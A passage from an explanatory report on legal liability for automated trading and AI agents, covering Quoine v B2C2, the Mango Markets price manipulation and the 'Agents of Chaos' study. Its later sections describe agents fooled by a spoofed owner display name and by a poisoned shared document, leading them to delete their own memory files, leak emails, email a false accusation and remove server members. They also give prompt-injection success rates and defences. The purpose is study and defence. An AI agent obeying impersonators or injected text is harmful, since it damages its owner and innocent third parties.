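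Lord Mance's test is harder to apply to less extreme prices. Other traders sold ether that night at up to 1 bitcoin, 25 times the market rate, and some at 0.05, only 25% above it. A court would have to decide how far from the market rate a price must be to count as an obvious error. Market makers also resell quickly, and if a court cancels a purchase after the resale, the market maker has to replace the goods at their current price. He answered that equity can refuse to cancel a contract where this would cause harm, and that nobody had argued it would here. That is fair to B2C2, but it means a trader can't know whether a contract will hold until it knows what happened afterwards.

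### Agents whose makers did not script their conduct

Boonen could explain in court why his program offered 10 bitcoin, because he had typed the number in. The developer of a language-model agent usually can't point to a line of code that explains a purchase. Thorley anticipated this problem and limited his ruling to deterministic programs, saying that the law would have to develop for a computer with "a mind of its own".

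Suppose a company tells its agent to restock laptops cheaply. A shop's website lists a $1,500 laptop at $15 by mistake, and the agent orders 200 of them overnight. If the contract stands, the shop receives $297,000 less than it would have at the correct price.

Under the majority's test, the shop has to show that a human knew about the mistake. The developer trained the model long before the shop made its error and has never heard of the shop. The deployer's staff were asleep. If they had told the agent to look for pricing errors, or had seen the first few orders and let it continue, their knowledge would probably be enough. If they had simply told it to buy at low prices, the shop would probably lose. Under Lord Mance's test the shop would probably win, since anyone in the trade would recognise $15 for a laptop as a mistake. His test works for any software because it doesn't depend on how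 the software reached its decision.

Courts could adapt the majority's test to AI agents, which often produce a written record of their reasoning. If the record noted that the price was probably an error, a court could treat that note as the deployer's knowledge, much as it would treat an employee's memo. This would bring the result closer to Lord Mance's, but it would also give companies a reason to keep fewer records.

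Neither test helps much when the false input leads to a believable price. Suppose the agent relies on an out-of-date price list and pays $1,700 for each of 200 laptops that now sell for $1,500. The seller has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the contract stands and the deployer loses $40,000. Forgers also have a strong reason to keep their numbers believable. The law of mistake is therefore a remedy for absurd trades, and it probably won't cover most losses from false inputs.

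### Later rules on automated contracts

Legislators have mostly settled the easier question of whether programs can make contracts. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

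The uniform act also has a rule on errors, but it protects an individual who makes a slip while dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10 on a website with no chance to correct it. When two programs trade with each other, the ordinary law of mistake applies, and it favors the mistaken party somewhat more than Singapore's does. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, the mistaken party can sometimes escape the contract if the other party had reason to know of the mistake. The uniform act's official comment says that if software learns to act autonomously, courts may interpret "electronic agent" to include it.

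The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is meant to support automation in international contracts, including through AI and in deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). The UN General Assembly followed in December with a resolution, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which passed without a vote. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. A separate Commonwealth model law aims to make enactment easier, as Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains.

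UNCITRAL's model law defines an automated system as one that can act without a person necessarily reviewing or intervening, whether or not it is deterministic. It therefore covers the non-deterministic agents that Thorley did not rule on. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Under an optional article, however, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

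That exception is closer to Lord Mance's view than to the majority's, because it doesn't require the programmer to have planned to exploit a mistake. It might have helped Pulsar, which never expected to buy ether at 10 bitcoin. But a court would still have to decide when B2C2 should have known this, and B2C2 found out the next morning.

### Safeguards that would have prevented the dispute

The trial judge listed seven errors and omissions by Quoine, several of them simple to fix, and said that without them Quoine would have avoided liability, or very likely would have.

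The first is to *stop when data is missing*. When the Quoter program lost its outside prices, Quoine could have paused forced purchases until someone restored them. B2C2 could also have let its program stop when the order book was empty. Boonen decided against this because the program was meant to run around the clock, while its two human traders watched it only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. A market maker loses income if it is offline for a few hours, but most companies would lose very little if their agents waited until morning.

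The second is to *check whether a price is plausible*. If Quoine had blocked forced purchases at more than twice the market rate, 309 ether could have cost at most about 25 bitcoin, or $30,000, instead of $3.7 million. But the check needs a reliable price to compare with. A check that used the Quoter program's broken feed might have failed too, so when its feed breaks, the check should use the last good price or block the purchase.

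B2C2 capped the size of its orders, but it calculated that size using its own benchmark of $50 per ether rather than the price in the order. An offer to sell 10 ether therefore counted as $500, although it would bring in $120,000 at the fallback price.

The third is to *agree in advance when trades may be cancelled*. Other exchanges already had such terms, and Quoine added one in September 2017, five months after the trades. A useful clause would specify the outside prices for comparison, how far a trade's price must be from them, and a deadline for cancelling. For example, the exchange might have 24 hours to cancel any trade priced more than 50% above or below the average on four named exchanges. A one-hour deadline would have been useless here, because Quoine didn't find the trades until the next day. A long deadline leaves market makers unsure whether they can safely resell what they have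 bought. A short deadline can work if the exchange compares prices automatically and somebody is on call when the comparison fails.

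## Mango Markets: a manipulated price and the person who manipulated it

In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg deliberately drove up the price of a cryptocurrency token called MNGO, whereas B2C2 had not planned the price distortion it profited from. A lending program that relied on MNGO's price then let him withdraw about $110 million of other people's money. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. A judge set the verdict aside a year later, partly because he found no evidence that Eisenberg had made any false statement to the program.

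### How the program valued collateral

Mango Markets ran on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. Users deposited cryptocurrency and could borrow other users' deposits against what they held. Without human review, the program added up the value of an account's holdings, subtracted its debts, and allowed a withdrawal if enough was left over.

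The program valued the holdings using a *price oracle*, a data feed that supplies asset prices to an automated contract. The oracle took the price of MNGO, Mango's own token, from three exchanges. Few people traded MNGO, so a fairly small purchase could move its price a long way.

Mango's users could also trade *perpetuals*, contracts that follow a token's price and never expire. If one user buys a perpetual from another at $0.04 and the price rises to $0.05, the buyer gains a cent and the seller loses one. Mango counted such a gain as collateral even before the buyer closed the position and collected the money.

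### Eisenberg's trades

On October 11, 2022, Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two Mango accounts. One account then sold the other more than 480 million MNGO perpetuals at just under $0.04 each. Because he was on both sides of the trade, one account would gain whatever the other lost when the price changed.

He next bought MNGO itself on the three exchanges that supplied the oracle. Within about half an hour the price had reached $0.54, and each perpetual had gained roughly $0.50:

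480 million × $0.50 = $240 million

The buying account now showed a profit of about $240 million. The selling account showed a matching loss, which it had no money to cover. Eisenberg used the profit as collateral to borrow and withdraw about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies. The price of MNGO then fell, leaving the collateral worth far less than the loans.

The oracle worked properly throughout. People were trading MNGO at $0.54, so a check that the prices came from the named exchanges would have found nothing wrong. The program was built on the false assumption that someone with a huge position in MNGO could turn it into cash at the latest price.

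### Checking a price before lending against it

A lending program can test a price in several ways, and each has a weakness that a manipulator can look for.

Using several independent price sources makes manipulation more expensive, because the manipulator has to trade in more places. Mango used three exchanges, and Eisenberg bought MNGO on all of them. A fourth exchange where hardly anyone trades MNGO would have added little to his costs. Exchange prices are also not fully independent, because traders buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which spreads a price rise from one exchange to others.

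A *median* is the middle value when the prices are put in order. If three exchanges show $0.04, $0.04 and $0.54, the average is $0.21 but the median is still $0.04. A manipulator has to move the price on two of the three exchanges to change the median.

A *time-weighted average* counts each price according to how long it lasted. Suppose MNGO trades at $0.04 for 50 minutes and then at $0.54 for 10 minutes. The average for the hour is:

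(50 × $0.04 + 10 × $0.54) ÷ 60 = $7.40 ÷ 60 ≈ $0.12

That is much closer to the old price, but still three times too high. The table shows what Eisenberg's 480 million perpetuals would have appeared to earn at the end of that hour under different rules.

| Rule for pricing MNGO | Price used | Apparent profit |
|---|---|---|
| Latest price | $0.54 | $240 million |
| Average over the past hour | $0.12 | $40 million |
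| Median of the past hour's 60 one-minute prices | $0.04 | None |
| Median of three exchanges, one of them manipulated | $0.04 | None |
| Median of three exchanges, all of them manipulated | $0.54 | $240 million |

With the hourly average, each further minute at $0.54 would have added about $4 million to the apparent profit. Eisenberg would have needed to hold the price there for nearly 28 minutes to borrow $110 million. Holding a price that high is hard because everyone who owns the token has a reason to sell to a buyer paying 13 times the usual price, and the manipulator has to keep buying.

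Averaging also slows the program's response to genuine price moves, so a program that relied only on the average would be as easy to rob in a crash as Mango was in a spike. Suppose MNGO has traded at $0.54 for a long time and bad news sends it to $0.04. Ten minutes later, the hourly average is still about $0.46. Anyone could buy the token for $0.04, deposit it, borrow against it at a value of $0.46 and never repay the loan.

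One safeguard is to lend against the latest price or the hourly average, whichever is lower. This would value the token at $0.12 during the manipulated rise and $0.04 during the crash. After a genuine rise, honest borrowers would have to wait up to an hour to borrow against the full value of their tokens, a minor nuisance for most of them.

A *liquidity check* compares the size of a position with the amount buyers would take. If exchanges could absorb only $2 million (an invented figure) of MNGO before the price collapsed, the program should value the position at no more than $2 million, whatever the oracle reports. This check comes closest to testing the assumption that failed at Mango.

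Mango could also have capped total lending against MNGO. A $5 million cap would have limited the loss to about $5 million even if every price check had failed. As with the split invoices, the cap would have to cover all accounts together.

### The conviction and why a judge set it aside

Prosecutors charged Eisenberg with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. He maintained that he had used a "successful and legal trading strategy" that took advantage of a flaw in Mango's design, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. In April 2024, a jury found him guilty on all three counts.

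Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict on May 23, 2025, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. He vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them. Eisenberg had been in Puerto Rico, and Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* quotes his lawyers' argument that "not a single act" in the alleged crimes took place in the New York district. The ruling on location doesn't make the trading lawful, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that prosecutors could still pursue those two charges.

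The judge went further on wire fraud and acquitted Eisenberg. The prosecution needed a false statement or promise, and it offered two. One was that Eisenberg had implied he would repay by using Mango's "borrow" function. The judge answered that Mango had no terms of service and that the prosecution had not proved that borrowing there carried any obligation to repay. In his view, the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral".

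The prosecution also argued that by borrowing, Eisenberg had given the impression that his collateral was valuable. The judge rejected this too. The platform had measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue".

The government appealed the acquittal and filed its brief on December 22, 2025. Because a jury has already convicted Eisenberg, the appeals court could restore the wire fraud verdict without a new trial. Prosecutors say the judge ignored Mango's user guide, which told borrowers they had to pay interest and keep their "Health Ratio" above 0% until they repaid. The ratio measures whether a borrower's collateral covers their debts. Prosecutors also say that fraud has never required a written contract. The appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Eisenberg is serving a four-year sentence for an unrelated crime.

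The promise to repay looks like the prosecutors' better argument. Borrowers owed interest under the guide, which makes it hard to read "borrow" as meaning only "access collateral". The health ratio is weaker support, because it may only describe the point at which the program would start selling a borrower's collateral.

The argument about the collateral's value is more difficult because Eisenberg entered no false figure but manufactured the one that the program measured. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) places his case among three recent decisions that went badly for prosecutors. The paper describes a type of manipulation carried out entirely by trading, without any false statement. Prosecutors have often tried to treat such trades as implied lies. A commodities manipulation charge fits this conduct better than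 wire fraud does, but the judge vacated the manipulation conviction over venue, so the case has not yet settled whether that charge applies.

The ruling does little to protect people who deceive agents in words. A criminal who sends a forged invoice makes a false statement in writing, as does someone who tells a language-model agent that he is its owner. Neither could use Eisenberg's defence that the program had determined the facts itself.

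### "Code is law" and the replies to it

Eisenberg's acquittal pleased supporters of the idea that "code is law", meaning that people may do anything a blockchain program's code allows. They argue that Mango's designers chose and published the rules, and that users consented to those rules by depositing money. On this view, the designers could have written the program to forbid borrowing against a sudden price rise, and a court that adds an unwritten rule afterwards makes it impossible for traders to know in advance what they may do.

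The lobby group DeFi Education Fund (2025) made a version of this argument in another criminal case. According to Inner City Press (2026), its proposed brief argued that due process requires the government to make new rules for novel technologies through lawmaking. The defendants, brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds from trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain in April 2023.

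The brothers baited the bots with proposed transactions. Prosecutors argued that they deceived their victims by switching the bait from a purchase to a sale, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. The brothers also used an invalid signature to trick a piece of software into revealing the bots' orders. Their lawyer replied that the bait included no promise about the order of transactions, and pointed to Eisenberg's acquittal. The first jury could not agree. In November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of wire fraud and money laundering, according to Toon's *Code is Law* (2026). An invalid signature seems much closer to a lie told to a program than anything Eisenberg did, so their acquittal may be the more serious defeat for prosecutors.

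The simplest reply to "code is law" is that code determines what a program will do, but not who is entitled to the result. If a faulty cash machine pays out $1,000 instead of $100, a customer who notices must return the difference. Prosecutors made a similar point in Eisenberg's appeal when they compared Mango's algorithm to the programs banks use to approve loans. They noted that humans controlled the algorithm and paused it once they learned of his trades.

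Another reply is that Eisenberg raised the price by buying MNGO on other exchanges, and Mango's users, whatever they had agreed to, couldn't give him permission to distort the price for everyone trading there. This also weakens the complaint about new rules, because American law banned the manipulation of commodity prices long before blockchains existed.

Even the judges who upheld the trades in Quoine would have asked what the human behind the program knew, and Eisenberg had arranged every step of his trades.

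The consent argument is stronger against Mango's designers than against its depositors. The designers could have changed the oracle, while a depositor probably had no idea that a few purchases on a quiet exchange could let someone empty the whole pool. *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal* (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, 2025) cautions against reading the decision as an endorsement of "code is law". The judge relied heavily on what Mango had failed to write down. Mango could easily have added a page of terms in which borrowers promised to repay and not to manipulate prices, which would have given the prosecution much of what it lacked.

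### What victims can recover

Mango's users were lucky to know whom to pursue. Eisenberg identified himself within days and returned about $67 million, or 61% of the $110 million, in a settlement with Mango's DAO, a "decentralised autonomous organisation" whose token holders vote on its decisions. Under the plan the token holders approved, Mango's treasury was to cover the rest, so much of the final loss fell on the holders of MNGO.

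A settlement may not prevent later lawsuits. In January 2023 Mango Labs, a company behind the platform, sued Eisenberg for the roughly $47 million it said he had kept, arguing that he had obtained the settlement under duress. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the SEC also sued him, and Akin Gump's *A Fractured Framework* (2023) cited the overlapping actions as a sign of how divided American oversight of crypto is. Neither regulator's case appears to have produced a final judgment.

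Fraud victims can sometimes recover money through restitution, in which a US criminal court orders the fraudster to repay them. Restitution requires a conviction, so Eisenberg's acquittal and the appeal affect whether anyone who hasn't recovered their losses can be repaid this way.

If the manipulator is insolvent, a court judgment is worth little to the victim. A victim awarded $1 million against someone who has $50,000 will receive at most $50,000, and usually less because other creditors share it. Restitution orders have the same problem. Law360's *2nd Circ. Ruling Limits Collection Beyond Restitution Terms* reports that the federal appeals court covering New York recently limited the government's power to enforce such orders. The lawyers it cites stress that the court needs accurate information at sentencing about what the offender can pay.

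If the manipulator is unknown, there is nobody to sue or prosecute. White's *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million* describes a theft from a blockchain gaming project in which an attacker created about 10 quadrillion tokens and sold them. A researcher estimated that about $1.87 million went to Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who owns what. That attack involved no price manipulation, but a price manipulator can hide stolen money the same way. Victims have the best chance of recovering their money if an exchange freezes it before it reaches a mixer, which may leave them only minutes or hours to act.

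The remaining potential defendants are the people who built or ran the program. Victims could argue that lending $110 million against a thinly traded token at its latest price was careless, and after Mango such an attack would be hard to call unforeseeable. But American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses when the two sides had no contract. A DAO may also have no company behind it to sue. In 2023 a federal court in California let a negligence claim proceed against people who held voting tokens in another lending project, bZx, after a phishing email led to a large theft. The court found it plausible that the token holders were partners in a business, and partners can be personally liable for its debts.

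A reserve fund or an insurance policy pays out whether or not anyone catches the manipulator, but few platforms can set aside $110 million in case of an attack. A limit on lending makes a reserve affordable. If a platform never lends more than $5 million in total against a thinly traded token, a $5 million reserve is enough to repay depositors in full after one such attack.

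## Agents of Chaos: language-model agents that obey the wrong people

Eisenberg had to distort a price to manipulate Mango's program. Language-model agents take instructions in ordinary sentences, so anyone who can message one can lie to it. *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, describes a two-week test in which researchers tried to deceive and break six agents. One agent deleted its own memory for a stranger using its owner's name, and later emailed a false accusation to its whole mailing list.

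### Six agents with email and a command line

The researchers built the agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and scheduled tasks. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine and had an email account. Its owner and other people could also reach it through the chat service Discord.

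The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. No software outside the model restricted which tools they used. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and would count as its deployer, but the agent could identify its owner only from text in its instructions.

Twenty AI researchers took part and found at least ten significant security breaches. The agents were less independent than their access suggests, since most of their actions began with a message from a human and their scheduled tasks often failed to run.

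### A changed display name

A researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent Discord ID did not match Chris's and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash could not see the earlier conversation from that channel, and it accepted the name without checking the ID. It followed the false owner's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher also renamed Ash and reassigned administrator access.

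Anyone on Discord can choose any display name, so the name did not prove who was writing. Ash had used the right check once, apparently because it could see the earlier messages, but nothing required it to repeat the check in a new conversation.

After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to report an emergency. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a man she named was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and asked the agent to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its mailing list, and within minutes several people asked her about the message. Like the person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class, a real person accused this way would have had no dealings with the agent or its owner.

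### Strangers' requests and a document anyone could change

Some attacks needed no false identity. One researcher complained to Ash about lost emails, blamed it for a privacy breach and said time was running out. He then asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine emails, without ever establishing whether he was entitled to any of them.

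Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number from an email when a researcher asked for it directly. When the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number included. Jarvis had reacted to the wording of the request, when it should have checked whether the researcher was allowed to see the owner's email.

In a slower attack, a researcher convinced Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people on the list from the server. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

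Checking the constitution when Ash saved the link would not have caught the later changes. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar danger called memory poisoning, in which an attacker gradually manipulates what an agent remembers. The agent can keep acting on the corrupt information long after the original source is gone.

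The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to pass on malicious instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and ignored fake administrator commands. In another test, a researcher posing as Andy, the owner of the agents Doug and Mira, emailed them to say that an impostor controlled his usual accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe the email, but they checked its story by messaging Andy's Discord account, one of the accounts it said had been taken over. An impostor using that account would have given the same reassuring answer. Verification has to use a channel that the suspected impostor doesn't control, such as a phone call to a number already on file.

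### What two weeks of attacks can establish

*Agents of Chaos* does not show how often agents fail, because the researchers were looking for examples of failure and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one found the private-channel trick. The researchers also tested only six agents, built on two models and early software, with much more access than a careful company would allow.

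A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and several of these attacks required no technical skill. But a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs to know how likely an attack is to work. Estimating that requires larger tests, most of which focus on *prompt injection*, where an attacker puts text in something the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

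### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The agent's software assembles this sequence from the developer's rules, the owner's request, the conversation so far and whatever the agent has just read, such as an email. Markers show where each part begins and what role it has. The model generates its next words or action from the whole sequence.

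Developers train models to give more weight to the owner's request than to an email. This training makes the right response more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model processes the email and the request in the same calculation, and no separate mechanism prevents the email from influencing what the agent does.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. An attacker could type a database command into the box for a customer's name, and a badly written program would run it. Programmers learned to send the program's own command to the database separately from the name, so that the database never runs the name as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and other text.

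A complete separation would also make agents less useful. An owner who says "do what Dana asks in her email" wants the agent to follow instructions in an email. Whether the agent should follow a particular sentence depends on who wrote it and what the owner wanted, and the agent may not be able to tell either from the sentence alone.

For these reasons, *Agents of Chaos* calls prompt injection a structural feature of such systems and not "a fixable bug". Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" when releasing Claude Opus 4.5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted the problem may never be fully solved. Developers have still made attacks much less likely to work.

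### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which participants wrote text to insert into an email, web page or file that an agent would read. To succeed, they had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

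Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. However, requiring concealment lowered the rates. An attack that moved money but left a clue in the agent's reply counted as a failure, even though a criminal may not care about the clue once the money has gone.

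Newer models do much better against known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had collected from its competitions. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. When attackers had 15 attempts, the best model from another company failed 9.2% of the time, and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the companies' models may have run with different safeguards.

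Fixed tests also become easier as developers learn from old attacks. The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The rate was 4.8% in the September results, which included 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios. The new attacks probably explain some of the increase, though other changes to the test may also have contributed.

Anthropic therefore also used an attacking program that Gray Swan had trained on the same coding scenarios used in the test. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 38 of the scenarios. When Anthropic turned on probes that inspect what the agent reads for signs of an attack, the success rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

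Without the probes, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter meant to prevent misuse for hacking had diverted about 64% of the requests to it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter had in effect weakened another safeguard, because a company that bought Fable 5.1 for its resistance to attacks would often have been relying on the older model.

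Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, since a real attacker doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That argument is reasonable for a criminal who sends the same email to thousands of strangers, but less reassuring if the target uses a popular agent product, because the attacker can buy a copy and practise on it.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found a higher average attack success rate than the competition did. Across its models, which include several older ones, a language-model judge found that the agent had been compromised in 19.6% of attacked runs. A simpler automatic check put the figure at 15.4%. Attacks also disrupted the agents' ordinary work. OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini, for example, completed 62.6% of its tasks under attack, down from 77.5%.

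### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each email has a 0.1% chance of working, a thousand emails have a 63% chance of at least one success. At that rate, if each of the million fake invoice emails that Microsoft detected had reached a separate agent, about 1,000 agents would have obeyed the criminals.

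Repeated attempts against a single agent usually succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for up to 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Doug and Mira, when it operated a computer through its screen.

| Model | First attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
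|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, known attacks | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The measured rates are lower because some situations are harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. This variation protects weak models less. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a very small open model and found that its responses to repeated attempts were close to independent. The model obeyed the attacker at least once within three attempts 86.1% of the time, and within ten attempts 99.6%.

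The type of task also matters. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a rate measured in one use of a model is a poor guide to its rate in another.

A company can reduce the number of prompt injection attempts even if it can't improve the model. Its email system could block a sender after the first suspected one, or limit how many messages from unknown senders the agent reads each day. An attacker can get around the block by using new addresses, but that takes time and makes the campaign easier to notice.

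### Authenticating the sender

The simplest defence against someone impersonating the owner is to check an identifier that the impostor can't change. *Agents of Chaos* suggests putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can compare it in every channel. It would be safer for ordinary software to compare the IDs before a message reaches the model, and to mark the message as the owner's only if they match. The model then can't skip the check or be manipulated into ignoring it.

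Verifying identity is harder when an agent works across many services, because one service does not recognize an ID from another. According to the Frontier Model Forum, existing login systems are also designed for predictable software and a single known user or machine. An agent may take requests from several people and then pass tasks to other agents, each of which needs to identify whose authority it is acting on.

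Authentication shows only which account sent a message, so it would not have stopped the wire fraud that Hardy described. It also does not detect malicious text in a document that an honest sender forwards.

### Labelling where text came from

An agent's software can label each piece of text with its source, or *provenance*. Some developers change how outside text looks so the model can recognise it more easily. Others warn the model in the prompt not to follow instructions in that text. The model can still disregard the label, because it is just more text in the input.

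Labels are much more useful when ordinary software enforces them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* estimates that a warning in the prompt reduced an attacker's chance of success within ten attempts only from 99.8% to 99.5%. With one set of rules enforced outside the model, the chance was 7.7%, or 23.1% if the model was compromised. A larger model would probably respond better to the warning, but software enforces the rules however the model behaves.

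### One malicious email in a divided agent

A stronger design splits the work between two models, so that the one reading untrusted text can't act and the one planning the actions never sees that text. CaMeL, an early example, turns the user's request into a short program. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose a user writes, "Summarise today's email from Harbour Supplies and send the summary to Dana." The email contains a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address.

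1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a program that finds the email, gets a summary, looks up Dana's address and sends her the summary.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its contents as outside text.
3. The reading model receives the email and is asked only for a summary. It has no access to the mailbox and no way to send anything.
4. If the hidden instruction fools the reading model, it can write a bad summary, but it can't forward any messages. The program has no step for that, and the reading model can't add one.
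5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks where the recipient's address came from. Dana's address came from the user's contacts, so the message goes out. It would have blocked an address taken from the email.

A conventional agent uses the same model to read the email and control the mailbox, so it depends on that model to ignore the hidden instruction every time. CaMeL's protection works even if the hidden instruction completely controls the output of the model that reads the email.

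The summary can still be false. The hidden text could make the reading model write that Harbour Supplies has changed its bank account, and Dana might believe this because the message came from a colleague's agent. The label helps if the interpreter keeps it on the summary and Dana can see that the claim came from an outside email.

The forged invoice is a harder test because the criminal doesn't need to change the plan. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill, the program already includes a payment. The interpreter can detect that the account number came from outside, but it can't verify that the number is right. The company has to add a rule, such as requiring the number to match the supplier's existing record or a person to confirm it.

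The division also prevents the agent from completing some legitimate tasks. If the user says "do whatever Dana asks in her email", the planning model can't write the program in advance, because it isn't allowed to read the email. CaMeL's designers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. At those rates, the protection makes an agent fail about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise have done. That loss seems acceptable for an agent that can move money, though perhaps not for one that only sorts newsletters.

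### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. Like a limit, it reduces the harm without making the agent harder to fool. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of abilities that together make private data easy to steal: reading private data, reading untrusted text and communicating with the outside world. The email attack needs all three, so removing any one stops it.

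An email agent could read messages only from trusted senders, see only one folder of the inbox, or send messages only to approved recipients. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which a web-browsing agent can't access the user's passwords or accounts. Each restriction makes the agent less useful. For example, a salesperson may have no use for an agent that can't read messages from strangers.

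Ash had all three abilities, plus control of its own machine. A list of approved recipients would have kept the false accusation from reaching most of the people who received it. With read-only access to its instruction files, Ash could not have wiped them for the false owner.

An agent can also receive permission that expires after a single task. This suits a one-off purchase better than a daily job such as updating a calendar, which would need the same permission every day. The agent could ask the user each time, but people may click through the requests without reading them. The PocketOS case raises the same problem with human approval.

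### Who can fix what

The Frontier Model Forum considers agent security a shared responsibility and, like IMDA's group, looks at what each party controls. Applied to the false owner, its division looks roughly like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it could have done for Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model responds to suspicious requests | Train it to ask for proof before irreversible actions |
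| Maker of the agent software | How messages, memory and tools reach the model | Check the owner's permanent ID in every channel |
| Deployer | Permissions, isolation and logs | Protect the instruction files and keep backups |
| Outside service | Its own accounts and access rules | Give the agent a reliable way to verify accounts |
| User | Which tasks and permissions to give the agent | Keep important data away from an experimental agent |

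This division makes sense for preventing attacks, because no single party could make all of these changes. It is less helpful for deciding who pays afterwards, since if five parties each left out one safeguard, each can blame the other four.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, puts much more of the burden on whoever supplies or owns the agent. The argument comes from Promise Theory, Burgess's theory of cooperation between independent actors, including software. Its basic rule is that nobody can make promises on another's behalf, so whoever receives information has to decide whether to rely on it. If a tool misreports its results, the agent has to reject them, and the agent's owner has "the ultimate responsibility" if it doesn't. Burgess treats the agent as a stand-in for its author or designer and expects it to protect users and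 remedy any harm to third parties.

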